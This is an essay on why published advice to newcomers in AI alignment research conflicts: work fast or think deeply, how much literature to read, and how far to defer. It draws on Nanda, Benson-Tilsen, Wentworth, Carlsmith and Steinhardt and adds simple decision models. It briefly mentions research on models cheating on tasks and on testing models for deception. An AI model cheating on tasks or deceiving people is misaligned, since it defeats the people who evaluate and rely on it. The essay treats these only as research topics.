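# Contradictory Advice on How to Do Alignment Research

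## What opposite advice do alignment researchers give?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than their builders. The field is young, and many newcomers start with online posts in which researchers explain how they work. These posts contradict one another. One experienced researcher tells newcomers to move fast, and another tells them to stay with the basic questions for as long as it takes. Some recommend reading a lot, while others advise against it. Newcomers also hear that they should rely on a mentor's judgement, and that they should take as little as possible on anyone else's word.

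### How researchers check a result

Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in how alignment researchers find out whether they are right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this difference in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He wants to know which parts of alignment research AI systems could safely take over, and that depends on which parts anyone can evaluate.

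In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, a single score measures progress. When engineers train a language model to predict internet text, for example, everyone can see whether its prediction error fell. A little alignment work is like this, such as efforts to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Most science has no such score. A biologist has to decide whether an experiment was any good, how to read the result, whether that reading fits the other data, and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, which he credits to feedback from experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof.

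Empirical alignment research, in his usage, resembles this normal science. Researchers run experiments on existing AI models, and when two of them interpret a result differently, someone can usually test further predictions that follow from the rival interpretations. Neel Nanda gives beginners a small example in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (September 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network as it produces an output. The beginner records the network's internal activity on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts the sad average from the happy average. The beginner then adds this difference to the network's internal activity while it writes, and has another model rate how happy the text sounds. As soon as the code has run, the beginner can see whether the rating went up, which would mean the difference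 captured something about mood. Researchers call the path from having an idea to learning whether it was right a feedback loop, and this one is very short.

Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics, often about systems that do not yet exist. It includes attempts to say what an agent is, to work out how a future system might go wrong, or to set an overall strategy. Carlsmith puts it in the company of philosophy and futurism. People think about the question, argue, and come to a view, but at no point do they get to see the answer. He rates the human record of evaluating this sort of work as pretty weak, and points to how widespread and stubborn the disagreements are. (Mathematics sits a little awkwardly here. Carlsmith counts proof as a good check, and so it is, on the theorem. Whether the definitions in the theorem capture what matters about a real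 AI system is a question that the proof leaves open.)

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, recommends that newcomers play a game called "Builder/Breaker". The player proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at all intellectual work), then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. Finding a flaw teaches the player much more than finding none, because the player may have missed one and has no code to run to check.

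Carlsmith counts work as conceptual if no experiment can help people evaluate it by the time they need to, so the border between the two kinds of research moves as models improve. He lists as conceptual a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. When they published it, models were too weak for anyone to learn much by testing it. Better models have since let researchers test more of the ideas from such early discussions.

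### Why newcomers rely on written advice

Alignment researchers often describe their field as preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic questions and methods. The word goes back to philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared framework that supplies scientists with puzzles to solve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. He also used "paradigm" for a solved problem that serves as a template for the next one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students absorb these templates by doing textbook exercises. Before a field has a paradigm, several incomplete and incompatible theories compete, and authors tend to write at great length because they cannot assume a common body of facts.

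John Wentworth, an independent researcher who lives on grants, applied this picture to alignment in *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency* (2021). He complained that "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems", and concluded that newcomers must spend a lot of effort explaining their approach to people who do not share it, and must read those people's explanations in turn. Kuhn, however, thought a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute, which takes more than explanation.

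The label also fits some parts of the field better than others. Nanda tells beginners in mechanistic interpretability to take a coding course, names the handful of techniques to master, and sets a limit of one month for the basics. This is close to what a textbook would offer, although he concedes that researchers have no consensus definition of mechanistic interpretability. Wentworth's advice to people who want to work on the theory of agency is less definite. He gives a reading list, notes that lots of people disagree with some of the items, and invites readers to add their own. He warns that a big debate might follow, which would at least show newcomers how much everybody disagrees. He also says that nobody currently knows the right combination of subjects for a researcher to study beforehand.

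The lack of a textbook would matter less if every newcomer had a supervisor. Nanda reports that when he began supervising, he was very surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in could make, and he tells beginners to make finding a mentor a major priority. The evidence on how many mentors there are is mostly anecdotal. A commenter under Wentworth's post says the community is short of supervision and suggests taking a good supervisor from outside the field instead. Nanda's guide is consistent with this, since he wrote most of it assuming the reader has no mentor.

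These posts often describe two routes into the field. One is a short mentoring programme, of which MATS is the best known in this literature. Its participants work full-time for several months, check in weekly with a more experienced researcher and write a paper. The other is posting on internet forums, above all LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish. Wentworth advised would-be independent researchers to read for a while, work out a strategy, post it on LessWrong and then apply for a grant. He added that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, but are much more likely to respond to someone who writes to them and asks.

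Someone without a place on a programme or a reply on the forum has only the advice posts, which were written by people who have never met them. One recent graduate commented under Nanda's guide that they would follow a link to an article that said to do something else, think it might be right, and carry on until the next article argued for a different course. The graduate thought they would have learned more by simply trying something.

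### The two main advisers

Nanda's advice comes from empirical work and a good deal of supervision. In a 2025 interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as the head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He mentors on MATS and had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025, when he published *How I Think About My Research Process*. He wrote the post for people in mechanistic interpretability and hopes it will serve "any empirical science with short feedback loops", but adds that it reflects his own experience and may not generalise.

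Benson-Tilsen describes his credentials as "only that I tried to solve the hard problem for about one decade", along with attempts, "with unknown success", to mentor others who were trying to do the same. By the hard problem he means designing an AGI that does what humans would want it to do. He thinks this is probably more difficult than anything humanity has ever done and that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to do it. He does not especially recommend that people try. Stopping research that makes AI more capable seems more important to him, and raising human intelligence seems a better investment. He warns that he wrote his guide in a single day, without caveats or evidence, and that it does not represent the consensus of the field.

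Neither Nanda's nor Benson-Tilsen's credentials go very far towards showing that their advice works. Nanda reports that people new to mechanistic interpretability often publish a top conference paper within a few months under his supervision. But these people applied to MATS, were accepted, and had him as a mentor, so their success is weak evidence that his post would help a stranger who has only read it. Benson-Tilsen has no comparable record, which is what his own view would predict, since he believes that the most important work is hard for others to recognise as valuable and so attracts fewer positions and less money.

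### The three disagreements

The table gives the three disagreements in the advisers' own words. The last is about deference, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons.

| Question | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Work fast, or think for a long time? | Nanda: "prioritise moving fast" | Benson-Tilsen: "Dwell in the fundamental questions of alignment for however long it takes" |
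| Read the field, or mostly skip it? | Wentworth: "read quite a bit of material from others in the field" | Benson-Tilsen: "I would suggest not reading very much more" |
| Defer to seniors, or trust your own judgement? | Nanda: for a first project or two, "lean on a mentor for guidance" | Benson-Tilsen: "defer as little as possible" |

The disagreements only roughly follow the line between experimenters and theorists. The sharpest contrast about reading is between Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen, who both write for people drawn to the field's foundational problems. Nanda, an experimenter, is closer to Benson-Tilsen than to Wentworth. He tells beginners "Do not just read papers" and suggests only a few key ones for a first project.

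Short quotations also make the advisers sound more extreme than they are. Nanda's line about moving fast refers to the exploratory stage of a project, when a researcher does not yet know what to ask. In *My research process*, the next post in the same series, he names moving fast as one of the most important mindsets in research as a whole, but alongside truth-seeking and prioritisation. Benson-Tilsen calls some deference normal and necessary, and wants newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned while doubting those researchers' background conclusions.

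### Conflicts about readers and conflicts about the world

Advisers can give opposite instructions because they have different people in mind. Nanda tells beginners "Your standards are likely too high", which helps a perfectionist but could do real damage to someone sloppy. An adviser who had spent years among sloppy people might well write the opposite without disagreeing with Nanda. Readers can sometimes tell whether advice is meant for them, because advisers often name their audience. Wentworth addresses people who already have technical skills and are excited to forge their own path. Benson-Tilsen tells anyone mainly looking for a job that his guide is not for them.

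Advisers can also disagree about alignment itself, in which case they would give even the same person different advice. Suppose a graduate is equally talented at experiments and theory, wants only to do the most good, and isn't worried about finding a job. Nanda has said he feels fairly confident that interpretability will do "genuinely useful things" for the safety of advanced AI, and would presumably have the graduate running experiments within weeks. Benson-Tilsen regards ordinary science as "great" but "too slow to solve alignment", and thinks that people who stick to neat empirical and mathematical topics are working on what is easiest to study rather than what would help most. They cannot both be right about where the graduate's next few years would help most.

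Carlsmith reports meeting people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. The forum post *Disagreements about alignment* connects such disagreements to the fact that alignment does not follow the standard scientific method, so researchers may not even agree on which lines of work could succeed.

Many pieces of advice contain two kinds of conflict, one about which readers the advice is for and one about the field itself. Benson-Tilsen sends job-seekers elsewhere, which limits his guide's audience, but he also writes that most people "don't do real alignment research", a claim about the field that many of its members would reject. Newcomers can resolve the first kind of conflict by working out which sort of reader they are. To resolve the second, they need a view on what alignment requires. They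 could take a senior researcher's word for it, but advisers also disagree about whether newcomers should defer in this way.

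## Should a newcomer work fast or think slowly and deeply?

The disagreement about pace is the easiest of the three to pin down, because part of it is arithmetic. The rest depends on whether people can learn much from quick experiments about the alignment of systems that do not exist yet, which is much harder to settle.

### Why Nanda recommends speed

Nanda starts from the fact that researchers usually begin a project confused. They need the result of one experiment to know what to try next, so they can't run all the experiments at once. The length of each feedback loop therefore limits how quickly they become less confused. Nanda considers short loops one of the big advantages of mechanistic interpretability over other machine learning research. Much of his practical advice is about shortening them further, for example by testing code on a small model before using the model of interest,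 or by training on a little data first to see whether there is any effect.

Nanda concludes that researchers should rank experiments by how much they expect to learn per unit of time. If one experiment might settle a question but take weeks, while a crude version takes an afternoon and gives only a hint, he would usually run the crude one first. He would often rather run several crude experiments from different angles than put a lot of effort into one.

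He also wants researchers to fail fast, because he regards weeks or months spent on a failed direction as one of the largest possible wastes of time. To discover as quickly as possible that a direction is doomed, he advises them to find the assumptions it rests on, then look for the quickest and dirtiest experiment that could refute each one. Wrong turns do especially little harm to beginners, since most of the value of their early work lies in what they learn from it. Nanda's guide for beginners recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each sprint unless the project is going very well.

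### How the pace changes during a project

Nanda recommends changing speed during a project. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into four phases: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation.

Ideation, or choosing a problem, can require a long search across several areas, or take almost no time if a mentor supplies the problem. Nanda suggests that newcomers without a mentor repeat and extend an existing paper.

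Exploration can start from a question as loose as what chat training changes inside a language model. The aim is to gain information, so this is the time to run lots of experiments without worrying about which is best. Nanda is fairly relaxed about rigour here. He doesn't mind if a researcher studies a single prompt closely, or believes something false for a while, as long as the researcher keeps trying to refute it. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck in this phase because they suppose they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step.

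The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. One of Nanda's examples is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message in the marker that ends it. The researcher then needs to look for other explanations of each result, compare the method with simple alternatives and check for bugs. A few hand-picked examples are no longer enough, because people easily pick the ones that support their hypothesis without noticing, so Nanda wants quantitative results, or at least examples chosen at random.

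Distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims and assembling evidence that would persuade a sceptic, which Nanda points out is harder than convincing oneself. He typically has the researchers he mentors start distilling a month before a conference deadline, partly because people often notice gaps in their evidence only when they write up their findings.

Nanda gives two warnings about going too fast. Researchers who are sloppy to save time can lose more time later to the bugs they introduce. They can also leave exploration too early by seizing on the first plausible hypothesis when it doesn't explain all the results. He thinks that during exploration a researcher should usually put most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

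Nanda guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless because the people who wrote them were not sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. This is one reader's impression, but if it is even roughly right, a newcomer who copies Nanda's speed but not his scepticism will mostly learn to produce useless papers more quickly.

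### Which check to run first

Most projects depend on several things all turning out well, so a researcher who wants to fail fast has to decide what to check first. Suppose a project faces two independent checks. Check A takes *a* days and finds a fatal problem with probability *p*. Check B takes *b* days and finds one with probability *q*. The researcher drops the project at the first fatal problem.

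Starting with A takes *a* days, plus *b* more if A turns up no problem, for an average of *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Starting with B takes an average of *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first total is smaller when *pb* is greater than *qa*, or equivalently when *p*/*a* is greater than *q*/*b*. So the researcher should start with the check that has the higher chance of revealing a problem per day of work.

The same rule works for any number of independent checks. If two neighbouring checks are in the wrong order, swapping them shortens the average time spent on that pair. The swap doesn't affect the other checks, because the chance of getting past both is the same in either order. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts all the checks by chance of failure per day.

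Nanda recommends *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt says he used to do the easiest parts of a project first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away the whole plan, along with most of the easy work. He made little progress for over a year. After he changed his approach, he finished a project every four months on average, although he says other changes helped too.

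For two tasks, Steinhardt's first method gives the same answer as the rule above. He thinks it becomes intractable for longer lists because there are too many possible orders to compare, but the swapping argument avoids comparing them all when the tasks are independent. He goes on to use a second method, which assumes that a fatal problem can come to light at any moment, with the same probability in each minute of work, whereas the derivation above assumes that researchers notice a failure only at the end of a check. Under the second method, a task that takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *s* has a failure rate of −ln(*s*)/*t*, and the task with the highest rate should come first.

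One of his examples shows that the choice can matter. An easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures show up only at the end, the easy task has the higher chance of failure per minute (0.0033 against 0.0025) and should come first. If failures can show up at any time, the hard task has a slightly higher rate (0.0038 against 0.0035) and should come first, because someone working on a long, doubtful task will probably run into the problem well before the four hours are up.

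Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice, and he sorts his chances of success into rough categories instead of calculating them precisely. He expects to gain more by looking for quick ways to learn whether a task is feasible before completing it. For example, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and look through some by hand before spending days setting up the rest.

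### Why Benson-Tilsen recommends depth

Researchers have to know what to check before they can decide what to check first. Benson-Tilsen, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, thinks alignment researchers have not yet managed to state their problems well, so newcomers have to work out how to think about alignment while they think about it. Minds are big and complex, and people lack the concepts for much of what goes on in them. He therefore wants newcomers to question things that hardly look like questions, such as what a concept is or how goodness works, and to treat their answers as provisional and keep returning to them.

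Adding people may also do little to speed up work on such questions. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates work that many people can do in parallel from work that has to happen in series. Many researchers can observe the behaviour of current models at the same time, but work that needs a good theoretical framework has to wait until someone develops one, and in the worst case until a new generation of researchers has grown up with a half-finished version of it.

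Benson-Tilsen's main exercise is Builder/Breaker, the game of proposing a safe AGI and then breaking the proposal. He thinks newcomers should play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then break one or two of their own and some more from the literature. He recommends starting with complete proposals, which have to include the hardest part of the problem somewhere. People who work only on components don't learn about what he calls shell games, in which the designer of each component can assume that another component will handle that part.

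When a proposal fails, Benson-Tilsen wants the player to draw a much wider conclusion than the failure supports. Someone who has thought for a long time about a chess-playing AI might decide that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. He would have this person consider whether the same is true of anything that isn't mind-like. He accepts that such a broad claim is much more likely to be false, but he wants the player to have a hypothesis to argue against.

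Steinhardt also tries to rule out whole approaches at once. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from what he knew after a couple of weeks. But he sets a higher bar for giving up on an approach. A failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to implement an idea, he says, and a feeling that something won't work does not rule it out. This caution seems especially important in conceptual work, where there may be no experiment to reveal a mistake. A newcomer who generalises boldly and then forgets to argue the other side could abandon a good direction for years.

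Benson-Tilsen's most serious criticism is that researchers keep to the topics that are easiest to study, which he compares to stumbling around under a streetlight. In the comments he compares aligning an AGI to reaching the moon with the technology of Ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes and eventually to useful lenses. The more mathematical work on agency is like the early steps towards calculus, which rocket designers would eventually need but which took a very long time to develop.

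The analogy illustrates his view but gives little reason to believe it. It applies only if alignment is as far from current methods as the moon was from Greek ones, which many experimenters would dispute. Benson-Tilsen also says he does not know what the faster route would be. Another commenter raises a similar but more testable worry, saying that nobody at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a theory that would justify extreme confidence that its techniques will still work on future models.

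Experimenters can reply that they don't choose topics only because they are easy to measure. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up some of its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models in favour of proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for an important safety problem. This partly answers the charge, since the team starts with the safety problem and then looks for something to measure. The team still has to judge whether success on the proxy would carry over to the real problem.

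Some theorists also worry about staying too abstract. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says that some people never operationalise their ideas, that is, make them definite enough to use or test, and so miss most of the value. He says others do it too early and settle for a makeshift definition.

Benson-Tilsen also values speed. He tells people to ask how they could have reached a conclusion faster, and to investigate the key questions early because a wrong assumption does more damage the longer it lasts. Builder/Breaker is also a way of failing fast. Benson-Tilsen differs from Nanda mainly over how long a newcomer should stay with a question that no experiment will answer soon. Nanda thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, with researchers following their curiosity and trying to understand a problem deeply, but he tells beginners not to worry about this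 at first because it requires well-calibrated intuitions.

### An illustration with two tests

A made-up example shows when each approach works better. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. A slow test takes ten days and is always right. A quick test takes one day and always rejects unsound ideas, but it also wrongly rejects 40% of sound ones. A researcher can give every idea the slow test, or can run the quick test first and save the slow one for ideas that pass. (Strictly speaking, any idea that passes this quick test must be sound. Suppose that the researcher needs the slow test anyway, because nobody else would accept the result without it.)

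On the quick route, every idea takes one day. Half the ideas are sound and 60% of those pass, so only 30% of ideas take another ten days. The average is four days per idea.

| | Quick test, then slow test | Slow test only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per idea | 4 days | 10 days |
| Chance that an idea turns out sound and confirmed | 30% | 50% |
| Confirmed ideas per day | 0.075 | 0.05 |

The quick route is better for a researcher with plenty of ideas. In 100 days it yields 7.5 confirmed ideas on average, compared with 5 on the slow route, even though the quick test wrongly rejects 40% of good ideas. The quick route would remain better unless that share rose above 80%.

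The answer can change if the researcher has only one idea. Suppose a confirmed idea is worth *V* days of work. The quick route is worth 0.3*V* − 4 days on average and the slow route 0.5*V* − 10, so the slow route is better when *V* is above 30. If the idea could be worth years of work, the researcher should not risk losing it to a crude test.

Most researchers are somewhere in between, because they can find new ideas but need time to do so. If each new idea takes more than five days to think up, the slow route produces more confirmed ideas per day even if the supply of ideas never runs out. Steinhardt says that ruling ideas out early has left him short of ideas more often than short of time to implement them. Someone in this position might benefit from testing the remaining ideas more carefully.

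Nanda and Benson-Tilsen are each right in different situations. A newcomer to interpretability can usually think of another small experiment tomorrow, and loses little by dropping one too soon. Someone looking for the missing concept behind alignment may get very few promising ideas in a decade, each enormously valuable if it worked. But the example assumes that the slow test is always right, and Benson-Tilsen's streetlight criticism implies that much current research has no such test. If he is correct, a researcher could confirm ideas at any speed without getting closer to an aligned AGI.

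### What coding agents change

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have made many experiments take much less human effort. Willison (2026) quotes the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to explore a new idea by clumsily putting something together himself or asking a student to run something short. He can now get a first answer with a coding agent and a few days of computing time, "basically for free, in terms of human effort". He doesn't know what this will mean for research in the long term, and doubts that anyone does.

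BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers on a 30-hour project to go faster by letting AI do all their coding. The reasoning is that they should be learning research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and that this develops only through many rounds of experiments. The piece advises them to check that the code does what they intended by asking the model that wrote it for a summary, then questioning the model until they feel confident. This seems a weak safeguard against the bugs that worry Nanda, since a beginner who can't read the code may not know what to ask.

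How much time agents save depends heavily on the project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a team working on parameter decomposition, an interpretability method that splits a network's parameters into simpler parts. The team had mostly been running repeated experiments on tiny "toy" models, and one researcher estimated that better tools for existing agents could make this three to five times faster. Two months later the team had moved to real models, where experiments took longer and the results were harder to read. The researcher cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times, and said that the job now required people to "think deeply" about which variants to try. The agenda was the same, but slower experiments had shifted the balance towards deep thinking.

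In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar estimate for the leading companies, guessing that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster by April 2026. He generally states his guesses in the post without arguing for them.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that judgement has already become the main bottleneck. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months, but he thought turning a vague worry into a precise question would take much longer to automate. For example, before testing a model for deception, someone has to define deception well enough to be confident that the test measures the right thing. Africa expects AI to make people perhaps twice as fast at this kind of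 work, with no dramatic change within 18 months. He concludes that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments and invest in researchers with good taste.

Africa acknowledges that his evidence on this point is limited. He knows of no good benchmark for turning worries into questions, and relies partly on what other researchers have told him. For instance, he reports that Greenblatt considers a lack of taste the main bottleneck in alignment, but also sees a key shortage of smart people to carry out research. Africa's conclusion is also awkward for newcomers. If BlueDot Impact is right that taste comes from running many experiments, newcomers can now practise it faster, but they may find it harder to get paid while they do.

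Agents can also come up with good ideas when there is a clear score to improve. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents spent a combined 800 hours over five days on a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They closed almost all of the performance gap that the experiment measured. However, their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. In later work, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the failure it describes in most detail, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

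These results suggest that agents are taking over some judgement as well as coding, at least where benchmarks exist. But deciding what a good benchmark score implies about alignment is one of the "fuzzy" tasks that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes as hard for people to supervise. The paper argues that the leading ways of training agents to do such tasks still have unsolved problems.

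The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how faster experiments affect the choice of pace. If agents made both tests five times faster but new ideas took as long to find as before, the slow test alone would take two days and the quick route would average 0.8 days. The slow route would then produce more confirmed ideas whenever a new idea takes more than one day to find, down from five days. Faster experiments would therefore push many researchers towards testing each idea more thoroughly. If agents also made good ideas five times faster to find, the two effects would cancel out and the researcher should choose the same route as before.

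## How much of the existing literature should a newcomer read?

Reading papers takes time away from experiments and one's own thinking, so the disagreement about pace carries over to reading. Four positions are easy to confuse. Nanda wants beginners to read little before they start, because they will learn what to read by working on a project. Benson-Tilsen also wants them to read little, but because he thinks the literature contains neither the answers nor the right questions. Wentworth wants them to know what alignment researchers have already tried, and to bring in ideas from subjects that few of those researchers have studied. Newcomers from established sciences often expect to learn the accepted results first and then add to them.

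### Nanda's three stages

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda divides the route into three stages. In the first, which lasts at most a month, or about 200 working hours, beginners learn some linear algebra, write a small language model from scratch, and learn four core techniques. One of these is activation patching, copying part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. Beginners can look things up while they code, but they should be able to explain each technique to a friend. Nanda warns them not to expect to feel finished at the end of the month.

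During this month he wants them to skim most papers and put a lot of effort into a few. They should read at least one in full, summarize it, and be able to explain why it was written and what problem it addresses. His *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* marks which parts of each paper to read closely and which to skim.

The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda suggests, for example, repeating an experiment that found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, then trying the method on another model. After each project, the beginner spends at least an hour working out what went wrong. When a commenter asked how a beginner could tell in advance whether a question would break new ground, Nanda replied that this ability comes with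 time and recommended "just not caring" at first.

Reading the literature becomes important again in the third stage, the sprints of one to two weeks. Nanda counts deep knowledge of the literature among the skills that are slow to learn, but thinks researchers need it throughout a project. It helps them avoid accidentally repeating old work, which he calls a common mistake, and find techniques to borrow. They also learn from it which rival explanations to rule out and which comparisons sceptical readers will ask for.

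Nanda puts projects before reading because "being grounded in a project will give you vastly more direction". Beginners who run into a gap in their knowledge during a project know what to read and why. He says academic types often spend months reading papers before writing any code.

Reading the literature can also lead newcomers to outdated topics. Nanda says that people who have followed mechanistic interpretability from a distance are often well behind the field. He lists several fads that produced many papers before researchers ran into their limits, including his own work on tiny models trained on artificial tasks. A newcomer who read only the best-known papers might pick a topic that most specialists have left. But they can only learn this from someone who knows the newer work, often by reading what that person has written.

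A project also won't reveal a gap in a newcomer's knowledge unless the gap causes a noticeable problem. In the exercise with happy and sad prompts, Nanda advises beginners to leave out the first token (roughly, the first word or piece of a word) when they average the network's activity, because the activity on that token is often anomalous. He also warns that chat models expect messages in particular formats, and that using the wrong format may make a model only slightly worse but still corrupt the results. In both cases the code would still run and produce a number. A beginner is much more likely to learn about these problems from Nanda's notes than from the experiment.

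A newcomer can roughly estimate how much to read before starting a project. Suppose the project would take *T* days, and there is a probability *p* that some existing paper shows it isn't worth doing. If *r* days of reading would certainly turn up that paper, then reading first takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*T* days on average, compared with *T* days for starting immediately, so it saves time when *r* is less than *pT*. If *p* is one half, it is worth spending up to a day and a half reading before a three-day project, and up to three months before a six-month one.

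The calculation leaves out anything the newcomer learns from the reading or from a failed project. Nanda's mini-projects are meant to teach, so a beginner loses very little by repeating old work, and the case for searching the literature first is even weaker. But the same person should read much more before committing to a long project.

### Why Benson-Tilsen thinks reading won't help much

Benson-Tilsen would give the same advice to someone with unlimited time to read. He believes alignment researchers haven't even stated their problems well, so a newcomer can't look up a list of them. Someone who had read everything written about aligning AGI still wouldn't have solved the problem. Newcomers can take inspiration from other people's writing, "but you cannot download the answers or the questions". He once collected some of the core challenges himself, but says newcomers probably won't find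 the collection very useful.

Yet he also complains that when the few people who study important questions share what they have learned, others fail to build on it. He wants newcomers to study those lessons, and he is wary of people who answer every argument with "what even is alignment?" He agrees that the question is important and that nobody has a satisfactory answer. But he thinks people often ask it because the definition of alignment is the easiest assumption to question, and because asking spares them from listening to someone more experienced.

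These two demands are compatible if newcomers read selectively, looking for what particular people concluded and how they got there. Benson-Tilsen suggests not reading "very much more", which implies that the reader has already read something, though he doesn't say how much. Someone who has read nothing could easily take this as permission not to read at all.

Nanda and Benson-Tilsen therefore give newcomers similar advice for unrelated reasons. If someone published an excellent textbook on the hard problem of alignment, Benson-Tilsen would lose his main reason for telling people to stop reading. Nanda's reason would still hold, since mechanistic interpretability already has good tutorials and he wants beginners to move on after a month anyway. If every experiment took a year, Nanda's advice would be much weaker, because people would no longer learn quickly from a project what to read. That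 wouldn't affect Benson-Tilsen's argument, which doesn't depend on experiments.

A newcomer shouldn't treat the agreement between Nanda and Benson-Tilsen as two independent pieces of evidence, because their reasons apply to different people. Nanda's applies to those who can start a small experiment next week, and Benson-Tilsen's to those looking for concepts that nobody has yet. Neither reason gives much support to someone planning a year of theoretical work on a well-studied proposal.

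### Building on work inside and outside the field

In an established science, students can build on earlier results because other people have checked most of them. Nanda doesn't think beginners can trust papers in his area that much, even his own. He is sure that at least one he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false. This is a good reason for beginners to start by repeating an experiment and then extending it, since they check the earlier result before relying on it. Conceptual researchers can't rerun an argument, so their nearest equivalent is probably Benson-Tilsen's exercise of taking proposals from the literature and trying to break them.

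Wentworth recommends more reading than either of them, but for limited purposes. In *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency*, he says newcomers need to know which strategies others have already tried without success, and enough of the jargon to explain their own ideas. He suggests skimming his list and reading closely only the items closest to the direction they want to pursue.

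Wentworth expects new ideas to come mainly from outside the alignment literature. He quotes alignment researcher Adam Shimi's observation that people who try to take a new direction usually end up taking the most obvious one. To avoid this, Wentworth tells newcomers to use whatever knowledge they have that others in the field lack. His own work on agency draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and the blogs that most alignment researchers read has probably occurred to someone already.

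This advice is most useful to people who already have an unusual background. Wentworth suggests that they try the problem straight away, and directs students to a separate study guide. Acquiring such a background on purpose may not save time. In a later post, he says he spent about five years on problems close to alignment before turning to alignment itself, and estimates that this cut only three or four years off the time he needed to become useful. He got other benefits from those years, but doesn't necessarily recommend the route to newcomers.

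### Do newcomers keep having the same ideas?

That later post, *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), contains the most direct argument against ignoring the literature. Wentworth was responding to people who wanted funders to support almost anyone willing to try alignment research. They reasoned that funders can't predict who will succeed and so should make many independent bets. He objected that the bets wouldn't be independent, because most newcomers propose the same few ideas.

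In Wentworth's experience, the most common proposal is to train an AI to help with aligning AI, for example by having it find problems in another system's plans. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest some version of this first. People who know less about the standard arguments often propose training on human feedback. More theoretical newcomers tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of this. He thinks most newcomers take around five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work.

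These figures are estimates, not counts. Wentworth describes the post as highly subjective and tentative impressions, and says that the five-year estimate rests on very limited data. But the pattern is plausible, because people with similar training who think about a problem from scratch will often have similar ideas, and without reading they can't find out that their ideas overlap.

Two commenters defended the common ideas. evhub denied that using AI to help with alignment is a crazy or bad idea and considered all of Wentworth's examples reasonable directions, but objected that newcomers offer them as solutions when they are "entire research topics unto themselves". Quintin Pope thought the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers gives the defenders some support. It tested a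 version of the idea that Wentworth ranked as the most common mistake, and the results were mixed. A newcomer can learn from the literature that an idea is popular, but popularity is weak evidence that it will work.

Radford Neal, also commenting, said that the standard reason for rejecting an idea may be wrong, and that progress may depend on someone noticing this. He thought newcomers would find it easier to question a dismissal they read in a paper than one they heard from a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gives the people he mentors fairly little feedback on their ideas. He wants them to find the holes in their own plans, preferably by arguing with peers, and regards reading more experienced researchers as a useful step toward doing so.

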